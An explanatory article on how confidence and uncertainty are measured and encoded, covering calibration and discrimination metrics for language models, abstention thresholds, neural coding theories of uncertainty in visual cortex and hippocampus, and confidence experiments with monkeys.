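# How Brains and Neural Networks Estimate Uncertainty, and Whether Language Models Know When They Do Not Know

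## What uncertainty is and how confidence is measured

Uncertainty is a lack of information about some state of the world. Confidence is an estimate of the probability that one's own answer or choice is correct. People and many animals make such estimates and act on them, for example by declining a gamble or learning faster from new evidence. Psychologists have measured confidence since the nineteenth century, when Charles Peirce and Joseph Jastrow collected confidence ratings for their 1884 study of small differences in sensation. Such ratings proved informative but fallible. The early psychologist Henmon concluded that "the degree of confidence is not a reliable index of accuracy". *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) finds that later research on memory, perception and decision-making largely supports him.

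Artificial neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal weights, also produce signals of uncertainty. An image classifier assigns a probability to each possible label for a picture. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, assigns one to each possible next piece of text. People now bring medical and legal questions to such systems, so it matters whether these probabilities carry any information about the chance of error. Without a usable signal of doubt, a language model can present a plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination, with the same assurance as a fact.

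### Confidence and two kinds of uncertainty

*Metacognition and Confidence* (Fleming, 2024) distinguishes confidence from certainty, though people use the words almost interchangeably in everyday speech. Confidence concerns the success of one's own judgments and actions, while certainty concerns everything else, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. A quiz contestant asked for the decade of Shakespeare's birth might think the year was anywhere from 1550 to 1580. That spread is her uncertainty about a historical fact. If she answers "the 1560s", her confidence is the share of her belief that falls in that decade.

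The example also shows why uncertainty is hard to study. The contestant is uncertain about a fact, Shakespeare's year of birth, but her uncertainty is a property of her beliefs. *Studying the neural representations of uncertainty* (Walker, Pohl and colleagues, 2023) builds its review of the neuroscience on this point. An experimenter can measure the tilt of a line on a screen with a protractor, but has to estimate an observer's uncertainty about the tilt from the input (a noisier image should leave more doubt) or from behaviour, such as a confidence rating or a refusal to bet.

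Statisticians and computer scientists also divide uncertainty by its cause. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the data, and more learning does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by comparing a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may give each answer a 50% chance in both cases. A dictionary would remove the uncertainty about *kichwa*, which means "head", but not about the coin. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models. More training text cannot help a model predict a fair coin toss better than chance, but new training examples, or examples in the prompt, can fill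 a gap in its knowledge.

A single probability does not show which kind of uncertainty it reflects. Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote the example of a weather forecaster who may be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or may put it at 20% while having too little data to trust that figure. Engineers therefore need another measurement to tell the two kinds apart, such as the disagreement among several networks trained on the same task.

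The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the coin and dictionary examples suggest. Two categories that overlap when a classifier receives one measurement per object may separate completely once it receives a second, so uncertainty that looked aleatoric disappears. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) describes a constructed case in which a hidden variable affects the outcome but the training data carry no information about it. The uncertainty comes from ignorance, since one observation made under different conditions would reveal the variable, yet more of the same data never reduces it. Likewise, ten thousand more English novels will not teach anyone what *kichwa* means. The usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as the kind that more data could reduce, holds only if "more data" includes data from a new source.

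### Monitoring and control

Metacognition is the assessment and regulation of one's own thinking. In Fleming's example, a student revising for an exam engages in metacognitive monitoring when she wonders whether she knows the material well enough. If she returns to the textbook because of her doubts, she is exercising metacognitive control, which means using the assessment to change what she does. Fleming points out that if her monitoring fails and she wrongly judges her knowledge secure, she stops studying, goes out with friends and is unpleasantly surprised on the day of the exam.

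Monitoring can also work well while control fails. A student may know that she is unprepared and go out anyway. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) describes the two processes as a loop in which assessment guides the choice of strategy, and applies the same scheme to language models. For a model, control could mean searching for a source, using more computation on a problem or abstaining (declining to answer).

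### How a language model arrives at a probability

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software cuts the prompt into tokens and represents each as a long list of numbers. The network passes these lists through many layers, which change each token's numbers according to the tokens before it. The final layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score. A function called softmax raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, which gives probabilities that add up to 1. The software then picks one token, often by a draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. In the first phase of training, developers feed the network vast amounts of text and adjust its weights so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. In post-training, they train it further on example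 answers and on ratings of its own answers, so a token's probability comes to reflect what raters rewarded as well as what usually follows in written text. Liu and colleagues note that training on human feedback can systematically alter the model's internal uncertainty. Steyvers and Peters (2025) write in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* that it may also discourage expressions of doubt, because human raters tend to mark them down.

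For a multiple-choice question, a researcher can treat the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A to D as its confidence in each option. Free answers are harder because each probability applies to a particular wording, so "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" split the probability of the same answer. Two common alternatives are to ask the model how sure it is, in words or as a number (verbal confidence), and to ask the same question many times and measure how strongly the answers concentrate on one option (output consistency).

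### Ten answers, two systems

Suppose two systems answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. System A gives every answer 70% confidence. System B gives its seven right answers 99% and its three wrong answers 90%. Which system's confidence estimates are better depends on the measure.

Calibration is agreement between stated probability and frequency. A forecaster has good calibration if it rains on 60% of the days for which she announces a 60% chance of rain. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

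ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total. All of System A's answers fall into one bin, with confidence 0.70 and accuracy 0.70, so its ECE is 0. If System B's two confidence levels fall into separate bins, the gaps are 0.01 for the right answers and 0.90 for the wrong ones, and the ECE is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.277. If the bins are wide enough to hold both levels, the average confidence is 0.963 against an accuracy of 0.70, and the ECE is 0.263. The ECE depends a little on how the bins are drawn, but System B is badly overconfident either way.

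A model can have a perfect ECE without helping a user decide which answers to check. System A, for example, reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. *CALIBER* (2026) notes that a model that does this looks well calibrated but provides no information about which answers are wrong.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its scale. The standard measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with a tie counting as half a win. The ten answers form 7 × 3 = 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. System B gives the right answer higher confidence in every pair and scores 1, the maximum.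 System A gives both answers the same confidence in every pair and scores 0.5, the same as a coin flip. Most real systems score between the two. Steyvers and Peters report an AUROC of 0.778 for GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on multiple-choice questions where the model was also overconfident.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. AUROC therefore does not detect the fault that would hurt a user of System B most, which is that the answers it gives with 90% confidence are wrong.

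The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better:

- System A: (7 × 0.30² + 3 × 0.70²) / 10 = 0.21
- System B: (7 × 0.01² + 3 × 0.90²) / 10 ≈ 0.24

System A scores slightly better. Squaring the errors keeps a system from improving its average score by overstating or understating its confidence. If an answer has a true probability p of being right and a system states q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

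Fleming and Lau show how to take the Brier score apart, and here the two systems look very different. The score equals the variance of the outcomes, plus a calibration error, minus a term called resolution, which grows as the accuracy at each confidence level departs from the overall accuracy. With seven right out of ten, the outcome variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both systems. System A adds no calibration error and subtracts no resolution, which leaves 0.21. System B adds a calibration error of about 0.243 and subtracts a resolution of 0.21, the most that is possible here. Its whole score is thus a fault of scale. Anyone with a record of its answers could relabel 99% as 100% and 90% as 0%, and the Brier score would drop to zero. No relabelling rescues System A, because one label cannot pick out three errors among ten answers. (Ten answers are of course far too few to trust such a correction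 on the next ten, and real evaluations use hundreds or thousands.)

Psychologists study the same two properties, but usually call calibration "metacognitive bias" and discrimination "metacognitive sensitivity". They have difficulty comparing people, tasks or species because AUROC rises when the task gets easier. Someone who guesses blindly between two options is right half the time and cannot tell the lucky guesses from the others. The usual remedy starts from d′, a measure of how well an observer tells two kinds of stimulus apart. Meta-d′ is the d′ at which an ideal observer would have produced the person's confidence ratings, so it expresses discrimination in units of task skill. Meta-d′ still rises steeply as a task gets easier, as *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) found in three large datasets, so researchers divide it by d′ to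 correct for skill. A ratio of 1 means that confidence draws on all the evidence behind the choice.

### When to abstain

Confidence becomes useful once a system can decline to answer, an option that statisticians have studied since at least 1970. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, with t between 0 and 1, then an answer with probability p of being right scores p points on average. Abstaining always scores t, so answering gives a higher average score only when p is greater than t.

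If a correct answer earns 1 point and abstaining earns t points, even a wild guess is worth making at t = 0. At t = 0.8, a system should abstain unless it is more than 80% likely to be right. Some evaluations state the threshold in the instructions, which is known as open-rubric scoring. Penalizing errors also raises the threshold. If a wrong answer loses c points, the threshold becomes (t + c) / (1 + c), so with a penalty of 1 and no credit for abstaining, a system should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

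The rule uses the true probability of being right, but a system has only its own estimate of that probability. The table shows the points each system would earn on the ten questions if it applied the rule to its stated confidence, and the points System B would earn after the relabelling described above.

| Points for abstaining (t) | System A | System B as stated | System B relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
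| 0.5 | 7 | 7 | 8.5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 7 | 9.4 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 9.85 | 9.85 |

At t = 0.8, System A abstains on all ten questions and scores 8 points. System B answers all ten, because it gives even its wrong answers 90% confidence, and scores 7. Its perfect discrimination doesn't help until someone corrects its confidence scale. It can then answer the seven questions it gets right and abstain on the other three, which scores 9.4. For deciding when to abstain, poor discrimination is therefore a more serious defect than poor calibration, provided there are past answers from which to learn the correction.

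The threshold doesn't depend on the source of the uncertainty. Confidence is 50% for both the coin and the word *kichwa*, so a system that must either answer or abstain should treat them alike. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede this for any agent that has to decide immediately. The source matters when the system has another option, such as consulting a dictionary, which is worth some effort for the Swahili word but not for the coin.

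### Presence, readout and use

A claim that some brain or network "represents its own uncertainty" can mean several things, and three questions help to separate them:

- Is information about uncertainty present in the activity?
- Can an observer read it out?
- Does the system itself use it?

Presence requires at least that neural activity changes when uncertainty changes, which Walker and colleagues call sensitivity. They warn that sensitivity is easy to find and to misinterpret. People are less sure of the tilt of a faint line than of a bold one, so any neuron that responds to contrast will appear to track uncertainty. To rule this out, experimenters hold contrast fixed, vary uncertainty in another way and check that the activity still tracks it (specificity). They can also check that the signal stays the same when irrelevant features change (invariance). Walker and colleagues cite an experiment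 by Michael and colleagues in which people sorted objects by shape on some trials and by colour on others. The same neural signal tracked uncertainty about whichever feature mattered on that trial, which a simple response to shape or colour could not explain.

Readout means that an observer can recover the uncertainty from the activity. Neuroscientists do this by fitting a statistical model to recordings. Researchers who study artificial networks often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property, such as whether the answer is right, from the network's internal activity.

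Neither presence nor readout shows that the system uses the information. A mechanic can measure the wear on a car's brake pads, and that wear affects the car's stopping distance, but an ordinary car does not brake earlier because its pads are worn. Walker and colleagues therefore treat functionality, meaning that the activity causes behaviour, as a separate criterion with its own tests. One reason is that a researcher's model may perform an elaborate calculation on the recorded activity, such as taking the standard deviation of a whole distribution. Its success shows only that the calculation is possible, not whether any later stage of the brain performs it. Other processes can also intervene between an estimate and an action, so a sound estimate may not show in what an animal or a person does.

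Most of the evidence on whether the brain uses its uncertainty estimates is correlational. In a fairly strict test, researchers show a subject the same image repeatedly and check whether chance trial-to-trial variation in the uncertainty decoded from neural activity still predicts what the subject does. A positive result can't be explained by contrast or any other feature of the image, but it could be explained by attention, which might drift over the session and affect both the neural activity and the choice.

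Interventions come closer to an answer, because researchers change the activity and record what happens to behaviour. In animals, they can silence a brain region. In artificial networks, they use activation steering, which adds a chosen set of numbers to the internal activity while the network runs. Such tests are especially worth running on language models, because Liu and colleagues report that a model often contains information that predicts its success or failure but doesn't change how it behaves.

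## How the visual cortex could encode uncertainty

A person looking for a ringing phone in a dim room can both see and hear where it is, and neither cue is exact. Suppose that her visual estimates of its direction scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, and her auditory estimates with a standard deviation of 4. If the two errors are independent, the most precise way to combine the cues is an average that weights each by its reliability, meaning one divided by its variance:

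weight on vision = (1/2²) / (1/2² + 1/4²) = 0.25 / 0.3125 = 0.8

Hearing gets the remaining weight of 0.2. If the phone appears to be 10 degrees to the right and sounds as if it is 15 degrees to the right, the best estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 = 11 degrees. Reliabilities add, so the combined estimate has a standard deviation of 1/√0.3125, or about 1.8 degrees, which is smaller than that of either cue alone. If someone then dims the lights until the visual standard deviation reaches 8 degrees, the weights swap, and hearing gets 0.8. To follow this rule, a brain needs to estimate how reliable each cue is at that moment.

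People come close to following the rule. Ernst and Banks (2002), in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion*, asked people to judge the height of a ridge by sight and touch. As the experimenters degraded the visual display, people relied more on touch, by roughly the amount the rule predicts. This result is the main behavioural reason to look for a code for uncertainty in the brain's sensory areas.

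Near-optimal precision is weaker evidence than it seems, however, because misjudging a cue's reliability may barely reduce precision. If someone believed that her hearing had a standard deviation of 3 degrees when it was really 4, she would give vision a weight of 0.69, and her combined estimate would have a standard deviation of 1.85 degrees instead of 1.79. Few experiments could detect so small a difference, so researchers set the two cues slightly apart and measure the weights directly. *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* reports that people treat their hearing as more precise than it is. Behaviour thus suggests that the brain keeps track of how reliable its senses are, though not always accurately.

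### Spikes as votes

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. In the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes, many neurons respond to the tilt of an edge. Each fires most at its preferred tilt and less as the edge turns away from it, a relationship called its tuning curve. The response is also noisy, so the same edge shown twice produces different numbers of spikes. Several tilts could therefore have produced any given pattern of spikes.

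Ma, Beck and colleagues (2006) proposed in *Bayesian inference with probabilistic population codes* that the brain uses this ambiguity to represent uncertainty. The likelihood function is a curve showing, for each possible tilt, how probable the observed pattern of spikes would be if that were the true tilt. A broader curve means that more tilts are plausible.

The derivation starts from an assumption about noise. Suppose that each neuron's spike count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean, and that the neurons vary independently. Write r_i for the number of spikes from neuron i, and f_i(s) for the average number it fires when the stimulus has the value s. The logarithm of the likelihood is then

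log L(s) = Σ r_i log f_i(s) − Σ f_i(s) + a constant

If the tuning curves cover the range of stimuli evenly, the second sum is about the same for every s and drops out. The rest is linear in the spike counts, so each spike from neuron i adds the same curve, log f_i(s), to the total. That curve is highest at the values of s that neuron i prefers.

More spikes make the likelihood narrower. If the tuning curves are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, n spikes give a likelihood with a standard deviation of 20/√n, so 25 spikes give 4 degrees and 100 give 2, as in the phone example. If one population of neurons responds to the sight of the phone with 100 spikes centred on 10 degrees, and another responds to its sound with 25 spikes centred on 15, a third population that adds the two responses has 125 spikes. Their centre is (100 × 10 + 25 × 15) / 125 = 11 degrees, and the standard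 deviation is 20/√125, or about 1.8. Adding the responses gives the optimal combination without a separate calculation of weights.

The sum works because adding log-likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, which is how probability theory combines independent evidence. It also works when brightness or contrast changes. If dimmer light halves every neuron's average response, the likelihood broadens because there are fewer spikes, but each spike still supports the same values, so the next stage of processing can use the same sum without a separate measure of brightness.

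Bays (2016), in *A signature of neural coding at human perceptual limits*, tested a related model against human behaviour. Eight people saw a faint striped patch for a tenth of a second, reproduced its tilt and rated their confidence. Bays fitted a simulated population of Poisson neurons to their errors. Near the limit of visibility, people made more large errors than a bell curve predicts. The model did too, because an estimate based on only a few spikes is sometimes far off. People were also more accurate when they felt more confident, even at the same contrast, and differences in the total spike count could explain this. Bays did not record from neurons, so the experiment shows only that such a code would fit the behaviour.

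Recordings from the cortex only partly fit the theory. According to *The Redemption of Noise* (Echeveste and Lengyel, 2018), the simple readout works across changes in contrast only if the mean and variance of the responses rise and fall in proportion, and a change of stimulus shifts the pattern of activity without altering its shape. In recordings, however, the ratio of variance to mean changes when a stimulus appears and when its contrast changes. Experiments have confirmed that a linear readout works in V1, but as of that review they had varied at most one irrelevant feature, such as contrast. Many features vary at once in natural scenes, and theoretical work suggests that a linear readout could then fail.

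### Activity as a series of guesses

The main rival theory, the sampling account, gives the noise a different role. It holds that activity at each moment represents one guess about the scene, drawn at random from the distribution of plausible interpretations. For the phone, successive guesses might be 10, 12, 9 and 13 degrees. Only the spread of guesses over time represents uncertainty, and it would be wider in a darker room.

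*Neural Variability and Sampling-Based Probabilistic Representations in the Visual Cortex* (Orbán, Berkes and colleagues, 2016) developed this idea for V1. Its main prediction is that the variability of neural responses directly encodes perceptual uncertainty. Some well-known facts about the visual cortex fit this prediction. As *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability* (2020) points out, responses vary most when there is no stimulus, and the variability falls as contrast, stimulus size or attention increases. Each of these changes gives the brain more information about the scene.

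Lowering the contrast can't distinguish the two theories, because it both reduces firing rates, as a population code requires, and increases variability, as sampling requires. A better test would increase uncertainty while holding the average firing rate constant. The likelihood should then stay about as narrow as before in a simple population code, while activity in a sampling code should vary more from moment to moment. Another brain area could also read the uncertainty from a single snapshot of a population code, but it would need time to collect samples from a sampling code. With ten independent samples, its estimate of the spread would typically be off by about a quarter.

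Sampling also predicts that activity in the dark, when there is no visual input, should reflect guesses drawn from the brain's prior expectations about what it is likely to see. *Spontaneous cortical activity reveals hallmarks of an optimal internal model of the environment* (Berkes, Orbán and colleagues, 2011) reports recordings from the visual cortex of awake ferrets of different ages. In older animals, spontaneous activity more closely resembled the average activity that natural scenes evoked, which a population code gives no obvious reason to expect.

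More recent studies tested whether the variability has the detailed structure that good guesses about natural scenes should have. *Neuronal variability reflects probabilistic inference tuned to natural image statistics* (Festa, Aschner and colleagues, 2021) compared recordings from macaque V1 with a model of inference based on the statistics of natural images, and found that the model accounted for features of the variability. *Relating natural image statistics to patterns of response covariability* (Farzmahdi, Kohn and Coen-Cagli, 2025) extended the approach to pairs of neurons. If two neurons respond to related features of an image, the guesses represented by their activity should rise and fall together, and the extended theory explains patterns of shared variability in macaque V1. These results strengthen the case for sampling, but a good fit doesn't rule out other codes that produce similar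 variability. In the code proposed by the 2020 gain study, for example, average responses encode the stimulus, and random fluctuations in gain, a factor that multiplies a neuron's response, carry the uncertainty.

### A direct comparison in the rat hippocampus

The most direct comparison of the codes comes from outside the visual system, in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation. It contains place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. While a rat runs, a rhythm called theta divides this activity into 6 to 10 cycles a second. In each cycle, the cells fire in a sequence that represents a short path from slightly behind the animal to ahead of it. Uncertainty grows along the path because the rat's future position is less predictable than its present one. Researchers can therefore compare low and high uncertainty thousands of times without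 changing the surroundings.

Ujfalussy, Orbán and Peyrache (2022), in *Sampling motion trajectories during hippocampal theta sequences*, analysed eight recording sessions, with 68 to 242 neurons in each, from four rats searching for food in an arena two metres square. They simulated a rat whose place cells used one of four codes, identified what would distinguish each code, and looked for those signs in the real recordings. In two of the codes, activity at each instant represents a whole distribution of positions. One of these, the "product" code, is close to the population code of Ma and colleagues. In the other, the "distributed distributional code", each cell's firing reflects how much its preferred area overlaps with the distribution.

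| Code | What activity represents at one instant | Prediction towards the uncertain end of the path | Result in the rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | A whole distribution | Firing drops, with about a threefold change over the cycle | Firing was highest at the uncertain end |
| Distributed distributional | A whole distribution | A more varied set of cells fires, so the decoded spread grows | The decoded spread did not change significantly |
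| Best guess only | The most likely position | Error grows faster than variation between cycles | The opposite |
| Sampling | One position drawn at random | Variation between cycles grows faster than error | Found in all eight sessions |

The comparison in the last two rows distinguishes a brain that makes one best guess from one that samples. If the hippocampus always represented the most likely path, successive cycles would represent similar paths, even when the rat then went somewhere else. If it drew paths at random, successive paths would differ from each other and from the route the rat took. The paths represented in the rats' hippocampus varied more than those in simulations with independent draws. Simulations in which each draw tended to fall on the opposite side from the last produced similar extra variation, and successive paths in the rats also tended to diverge in this way. This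 pattern covers the range of possibilities in fewer draws, which would help because sampling is slow. At 6 to 10 cycles a second, ten draws take 1 to 1.7 seconds.

These results are evidence against a simple population code in the hippocampus, but the measurements are rough. Decoding a position from 20 milliseconds of activity gave an error of at least 16 to 30 centimetres, while a typical path was about 20 centimetres long. The conclusion therefore depends on averages over many cycles and on how well the simulations captured each code. The theta rhythm may also change firing rates for reasons unrelated to uncertainty, which could hide the drop that the product code predicts. A result about planned routes doesn't settle how V1 encodes the tilt of a line, since a rat can consider several paths over a second or two, while a glance often lasts a fraction of a second. The analysis also doesn't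 show that the rats used the variation to choose where to go.

### Reading uncertainty from human brain scans

Whichever code the visual cortex uses for uncertainty, that uncertainty should affect people's behaviour. *Sensory uncertainty decoded from visual cortex predicts behavior* (Van Bergen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) tested this with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen. In the scanner, eighteen people looked at striped patterns with random tilts and reported each tilt by rotating a bar. The researchers modelled how each small volume of the visual cortex responded to tilt, and how noise was shared between volumes. They then inverted this model to estimate, from a single trial's scan, how probable each tilt was. They used the width of the resulting distribution to measure uncertainty.

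The decoded distributions were wider for oblique tilts, which people judge less precisely than vertical or horizontal ones. People's reports also varied more when the distribution was wider. This link alone doesn't show that the brain uses its uncertainty, because a noisy signal would widen the distribution and scatter the reports even if the brain ignored the noise. The bias in people's reports is more informative. Reports are biased away from vertical and horizontal, and the bias was stronger on trials with greater decoded uncertainty. Bayesian models predict this if people rely more on their expectations when the sensory evidence is poor.

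Later work found similar links. A conference abstract, *Contrast-related uncertainty is represented probabilistically in visual cortical activity*, varied the contrast of the pattern between 1%, 5% and 10% and found that the decoded distribution was wider at lower contrasts. Van Bergen and Jehee (2019) studied serial dependence, the tendency for a judgment to drift towards what the person saw just before. The previous pattern acts like a second cue, and people relied less on the current one when the decoded uncertainty about it was high. Geurts, Cooke and colleagues (2022) found in *Subjective confidence reflects representation of Bayesian probability in cortex* that people's reported confidence also tracks the decoded distribution.

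The scans can't show which code the neurons use. Each measurement combines the activity of a very large number of neurons over several seconds, which hides both individual spikes and rapid sequences of guesses.

### Does the brain use what the decoder finds?

Neuroscientists disagree about how much such decoding proves. *Probabilistic brains* (Pouget, Beck and colleagues, 2013) describes the evidence that the brain represents probability distributions as strong. But *The case against full probability distributions* points out that the visual system represents a stimulus differently at different stages of processing, so an experimenter might extract a detailed distribution from sensory cortex even if the areas that make decisions receive only a single best estimate.

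Walker, Cotton and colleagues (2020) addressed this objection in *A neural basis of probabilistic computation in visual cortex*. They trained two macaques to sort striped patterns into two categories by tilt. Both categories had the same average tilt, but the standard deviation was 3 degrees in the narrow category and 15 degrees in the wide one. A tilt close to the average probably came from the narrow category, and one far from it almost certainly came from the wide category.

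The best boundary between them depends on how well the animal can see. Suppose that the animal's measurement of the tilt has random error with standard deviation σ. Measured tilts then have a variance of v₁ = 3² + σ² in the narrow category and v₂ = 15² + σ² in the wide one. If both categories are equally common, the animal should choose the narrow category when the measured tilt x, counted from the average, satisfies

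x² < ln(v₂/v₁) × v₁v₂ / (v₂ − v₁)

The boundary lies 5.5 degrees from the average with perfect vision, 8.9 degrees if σ is 5, and 13.4 degrees if σ is 10. A pattern that appears tilted by 7 degrees belongs in the wide category if vision is perfect, but in the narrow one if σ is 5, because blurred vision often makes a small tilt look larger. An animal that ignored its uncertainty would use the same boundary whatever the value of σ.

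The researchers recorded from V1 with a grid of 96 electrodes while the contrast of the patterns changed from trial to trial. They trained an artificial neural network to turn the recorded activity into a likelihood function for the tilt. They then used this function in a model of the monkeys' decisions and compared that model with one whose likelihood function could shift from side to side but always kept the same shape. The model in which the shape could vary predicted the monkeys' choices better.

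The advantage remained when the researchers compared trials with the same contrast, so differences in contrast don't explain this result. The predictions became worse when they swapped the shapes of the likelihoods between trials with matching stimuli but left the centres in place. The random trial-to-trial differences in shape must therefore have carried information about the monkey's choice. The network's training used only the tilt of the pattern, so it had not learned to pick out whatever predicted the choices.

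This makes it much harder to argue that the decoded uncertainty is irrelevant to behaviour. But the evidence is correlational, so drifting attention remains a possible explanation. V1 also receives feedback from areas involved in decisions, so some of the fluctuations might result from a developing choice instead of contributing to it. The researchers did not alter V1 activity to test these possibilities.

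The result also does not show how much of the distribution reaches the areas that make the decision. A best estimate and a rough measure of its reliability, perhaps as simple as the total spike count, would be enough to move the boundary. *Motion direction is represented as a bimodal probability distribution* (Chetverikov and Jehee, 2023) used a different task and found distributions with two peaks in human fMRI data. A moving object can leave a visual streak, and the streak's orientation fits two opposite directions of motion. The positions of the peaks predicted the size and direction of people's errors. In this case the visual cortex seems to carry more than a centre and a width, but Walker and colleagues treat it as an open question whether people use full distributions or simpler summaries in their decisions.

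The 2020 study doesn't distinguish between population codes and sampling either, because its network could learn any relationship between neural activity and tilt. Researchers could test more strongly whether the animal uses the width of the likelihood by intervening directly in V1 to broaden it without moving its centre, then checking whether the animal shifts its category boundary by the amount the formula predicts.

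## Monkeys that decline a gamble and rats that wait

Animals cannot rate their confidence on a scale, so researchers use rewards to get them to reveal it. In one method, the animal can take a smaller but certain reward instead of betting that its judgment is right. Researchers have since adapted this method for language models. In another, the animal waits for a reward that comes only if its choice was right, and researchers measure how soon it gives up. Both tasks let researchers look for the brain activity behind confidence and, in some experiments, change that activity to see whether behaviour changes too.

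### A safe reward after the dots

In *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, Kiani and Shadlen (2009) trained two rhesus monkeys to watch a patch of flickering dots and judge which of two opposite directions the dots were moving in. The share of dots that moved together, called the coherence, ranged from 0 to 51.2%, and the rest jumped about at random. The display lasted 0.1 to 0.9 seconds. After a delay, the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. It got a drink for a right answer and a short timeout for a wrong one.

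On a random half of the trials, a third, safe target appeared during the delay, at least half a second after the dots disappeared. Looking at it always earned a drink about 80% as large as the drink for a correct answer. The monkey couldn't know in advance whether the safe target would appear, so it had to judge the direction every time. Ignoring the timeouts, the threshold rule for abstention implies that a monkey trying to drink as much as possible should choose the safe target whenever its chance of being right is below about 80%.

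The monkeys took the safe target more often when the motion was weak or brief. At almost every motion strength and duration, they were also more accurate on trials where they turned it down than on trials where it never appeared.

### Could the monkeys have learned which displays pay badly?

The monkeys' preference for the safe target on hard trials has a simple explanation that doesn't involve confidence. They completed about 150,000 trials between them, enough to learn that judging weak, brief displays earns fewer rewards. An animal could learn this the way it learns to avoid a bitter fruit, without assessing its own decisions.

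The gain in accuracy is much harder to explain in this way. Suppose a monkey would get 70 of 100 equally difficult trials right if it judged them all. If it takes the safe target on 40 of them simply because such displays bring little reward, its refusals are unrelated to its errors, and it will still get about 70% of the other 60 right. To do better, it has to decline more often when it is about to be wrong. If 20 of the 40 trials it declines would have been errors, it gets 50 of the remaining 60 right, or 83%.

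Two random displays with the same coherence differ in detail, so the monkeys might have chosen the safe target when they recognised a harder display. To rule this out, Kiani and Shadlen repeated exactly the same sequence of dots on half of the trials at each coherence in 114 of the 200 sessions. The monkeys were still more accurate when they had turned down the safe target. Because the dots were identical, the difference must have come from variation within the animal.

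Some researchers still doubt that such tasks measure confidence in a decision. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, point out that an animal might decline the gamble when its attention or motivation is low. A monkey that declined when drowsy would also be more accurate on the trials where it gambled, and its drowsiness would vary even if the dots stayed the same.

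Kiani and Shadlen suggest that a monkey could also learn which states of its own neurons tend to precede a reward. That would still count as confidence, but it would not require the monkey to be aware of any doubt. They see no need for a separate metacognitive process to explain their results.

### Why the same evidence can justify different confidence

The usual model of such decisions is accumulation to a bound. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012) describes how each moment of a noisy display provides a small piece of evidence, which the brain adds to a running total. If evidence for rightward motion counts as positive and evidence for leftward motion as negative, the total drifts up when the dots move right and down when they move left. Higher coherence makes it drift faster, and noise makes it wander. When the total reaches a fixed level in either direction,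 called a bound, the animal commits to a choice. If the dots disappear first, the animal chooses according to the total's sign. A higher bound makes decisions slower but more accurate.

Confidence is difficult to fit into this model. If every decision ends when the total reaches the same bound, confidence based on the total alone would never vary. The time taken to reach the bound provides the missing information, because a total that builds up quickly is a sign of strong motion.

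A simplified example shows how much time can matter. Suppose that each piece of evidence is a vote for left or right, and that the observer decides as soon as one side leads by four votes. In easy displays, 80% of the votes favour the true direction, and in hard ones only 55% do. The two kinds are equally common, and the observer doesn't know which kind it is watching. If the first four votes all favour the right, the probability that the dots are moving right is

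(0.8⁴ + 0.55⁴) / (0.8⁴ + 0.55⁴ + 0.2⁴ + 0.45⁴) ≈ 0.92

If the lead of four comes only after 40 votes, with 22 for right and 18 for left, the display is almost certainly a hard one, and the same calculation gives a probability of 0.69. The observer should be less confident after the longer decision, even though the lead is the same. This is only because the observer doesn't know how hard the display is. If the observer knew it was hard, a lead of four would give a probability of 0.69 however many votes it took.

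Kiani and Shadlen built a model in which confidence depends on both the total and the time. It had three adjustable numbers: how strongly coherence drives the total, the height of the bound, and the level of confidence below which the monkey takes the safe target. They fitted these to the monkeys' accuracy when no safe target appeared and to how often the monkeys chose the safe target when it did. They then used the model to predict the monkeys' accuracy after turning down the safe target. They had not used this accuracy in the fit, and the predictions explained 95% of its variation across conditions.

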